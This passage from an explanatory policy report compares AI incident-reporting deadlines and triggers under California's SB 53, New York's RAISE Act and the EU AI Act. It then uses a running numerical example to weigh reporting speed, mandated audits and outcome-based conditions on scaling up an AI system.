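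The EU AI Act covers a wider range of systems and harms. For high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, the text adopted in 2024 also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer's determination that an incident has occurred |
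| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At most 15 days, less for some incidents | The provider's awareness of a serious incident |

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's usual one, but the two start at different points. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, under which the 72 hours run from the determination that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates for a month before reaching that conclusion could still report on time. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

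Many slow harms would never trigger American reporting deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists incidents such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Neither a gradual loss of clinical skill nor emotional dependence that causes no physical injury fits these categories.

Faster reporting can prevent much less loss than faster discovery. The two American deadlines differ by 12 days. In the running example, society loses 19 for each month a harmful system is in use, so acting 12 days earlier would prevent a loss of about 7.6, and only if a regulator or the developer stopped the system as soon as the report arrived. Society loses 114 during the six-month blind period.

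Some rules require developers to look for problems. California's law makes them send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These assessments could reveal a danger before it causes an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If problems arise evenly over the year and the auditor can detect them, an annual audit finds them an average of six months after they arise.

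The EU's monitoring duty comes closest to shortening the time between an AI system's use and the discovery of harm, because it applies before anyone has reported a problem. How much it helps depends on what providers measure.

Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for harm, for the reason that Figueroa and colleagues give. If the reporting deadline is counted from when a developer discovers harm, a developer that avoids discovering it has nothing to report. A regulator could reverse this incentive by making expansion depend on results. In the running example, it could hold use at a tenth of full scale until the developer submits outcomes for the first month's users. The developer would lose 0.9 in benefits for every month without those outcomes. The regulator would also have to specify the measurement, such as a timed test of manual planning, so that the developer could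 not satisfy the condition with a test that never detects harm.
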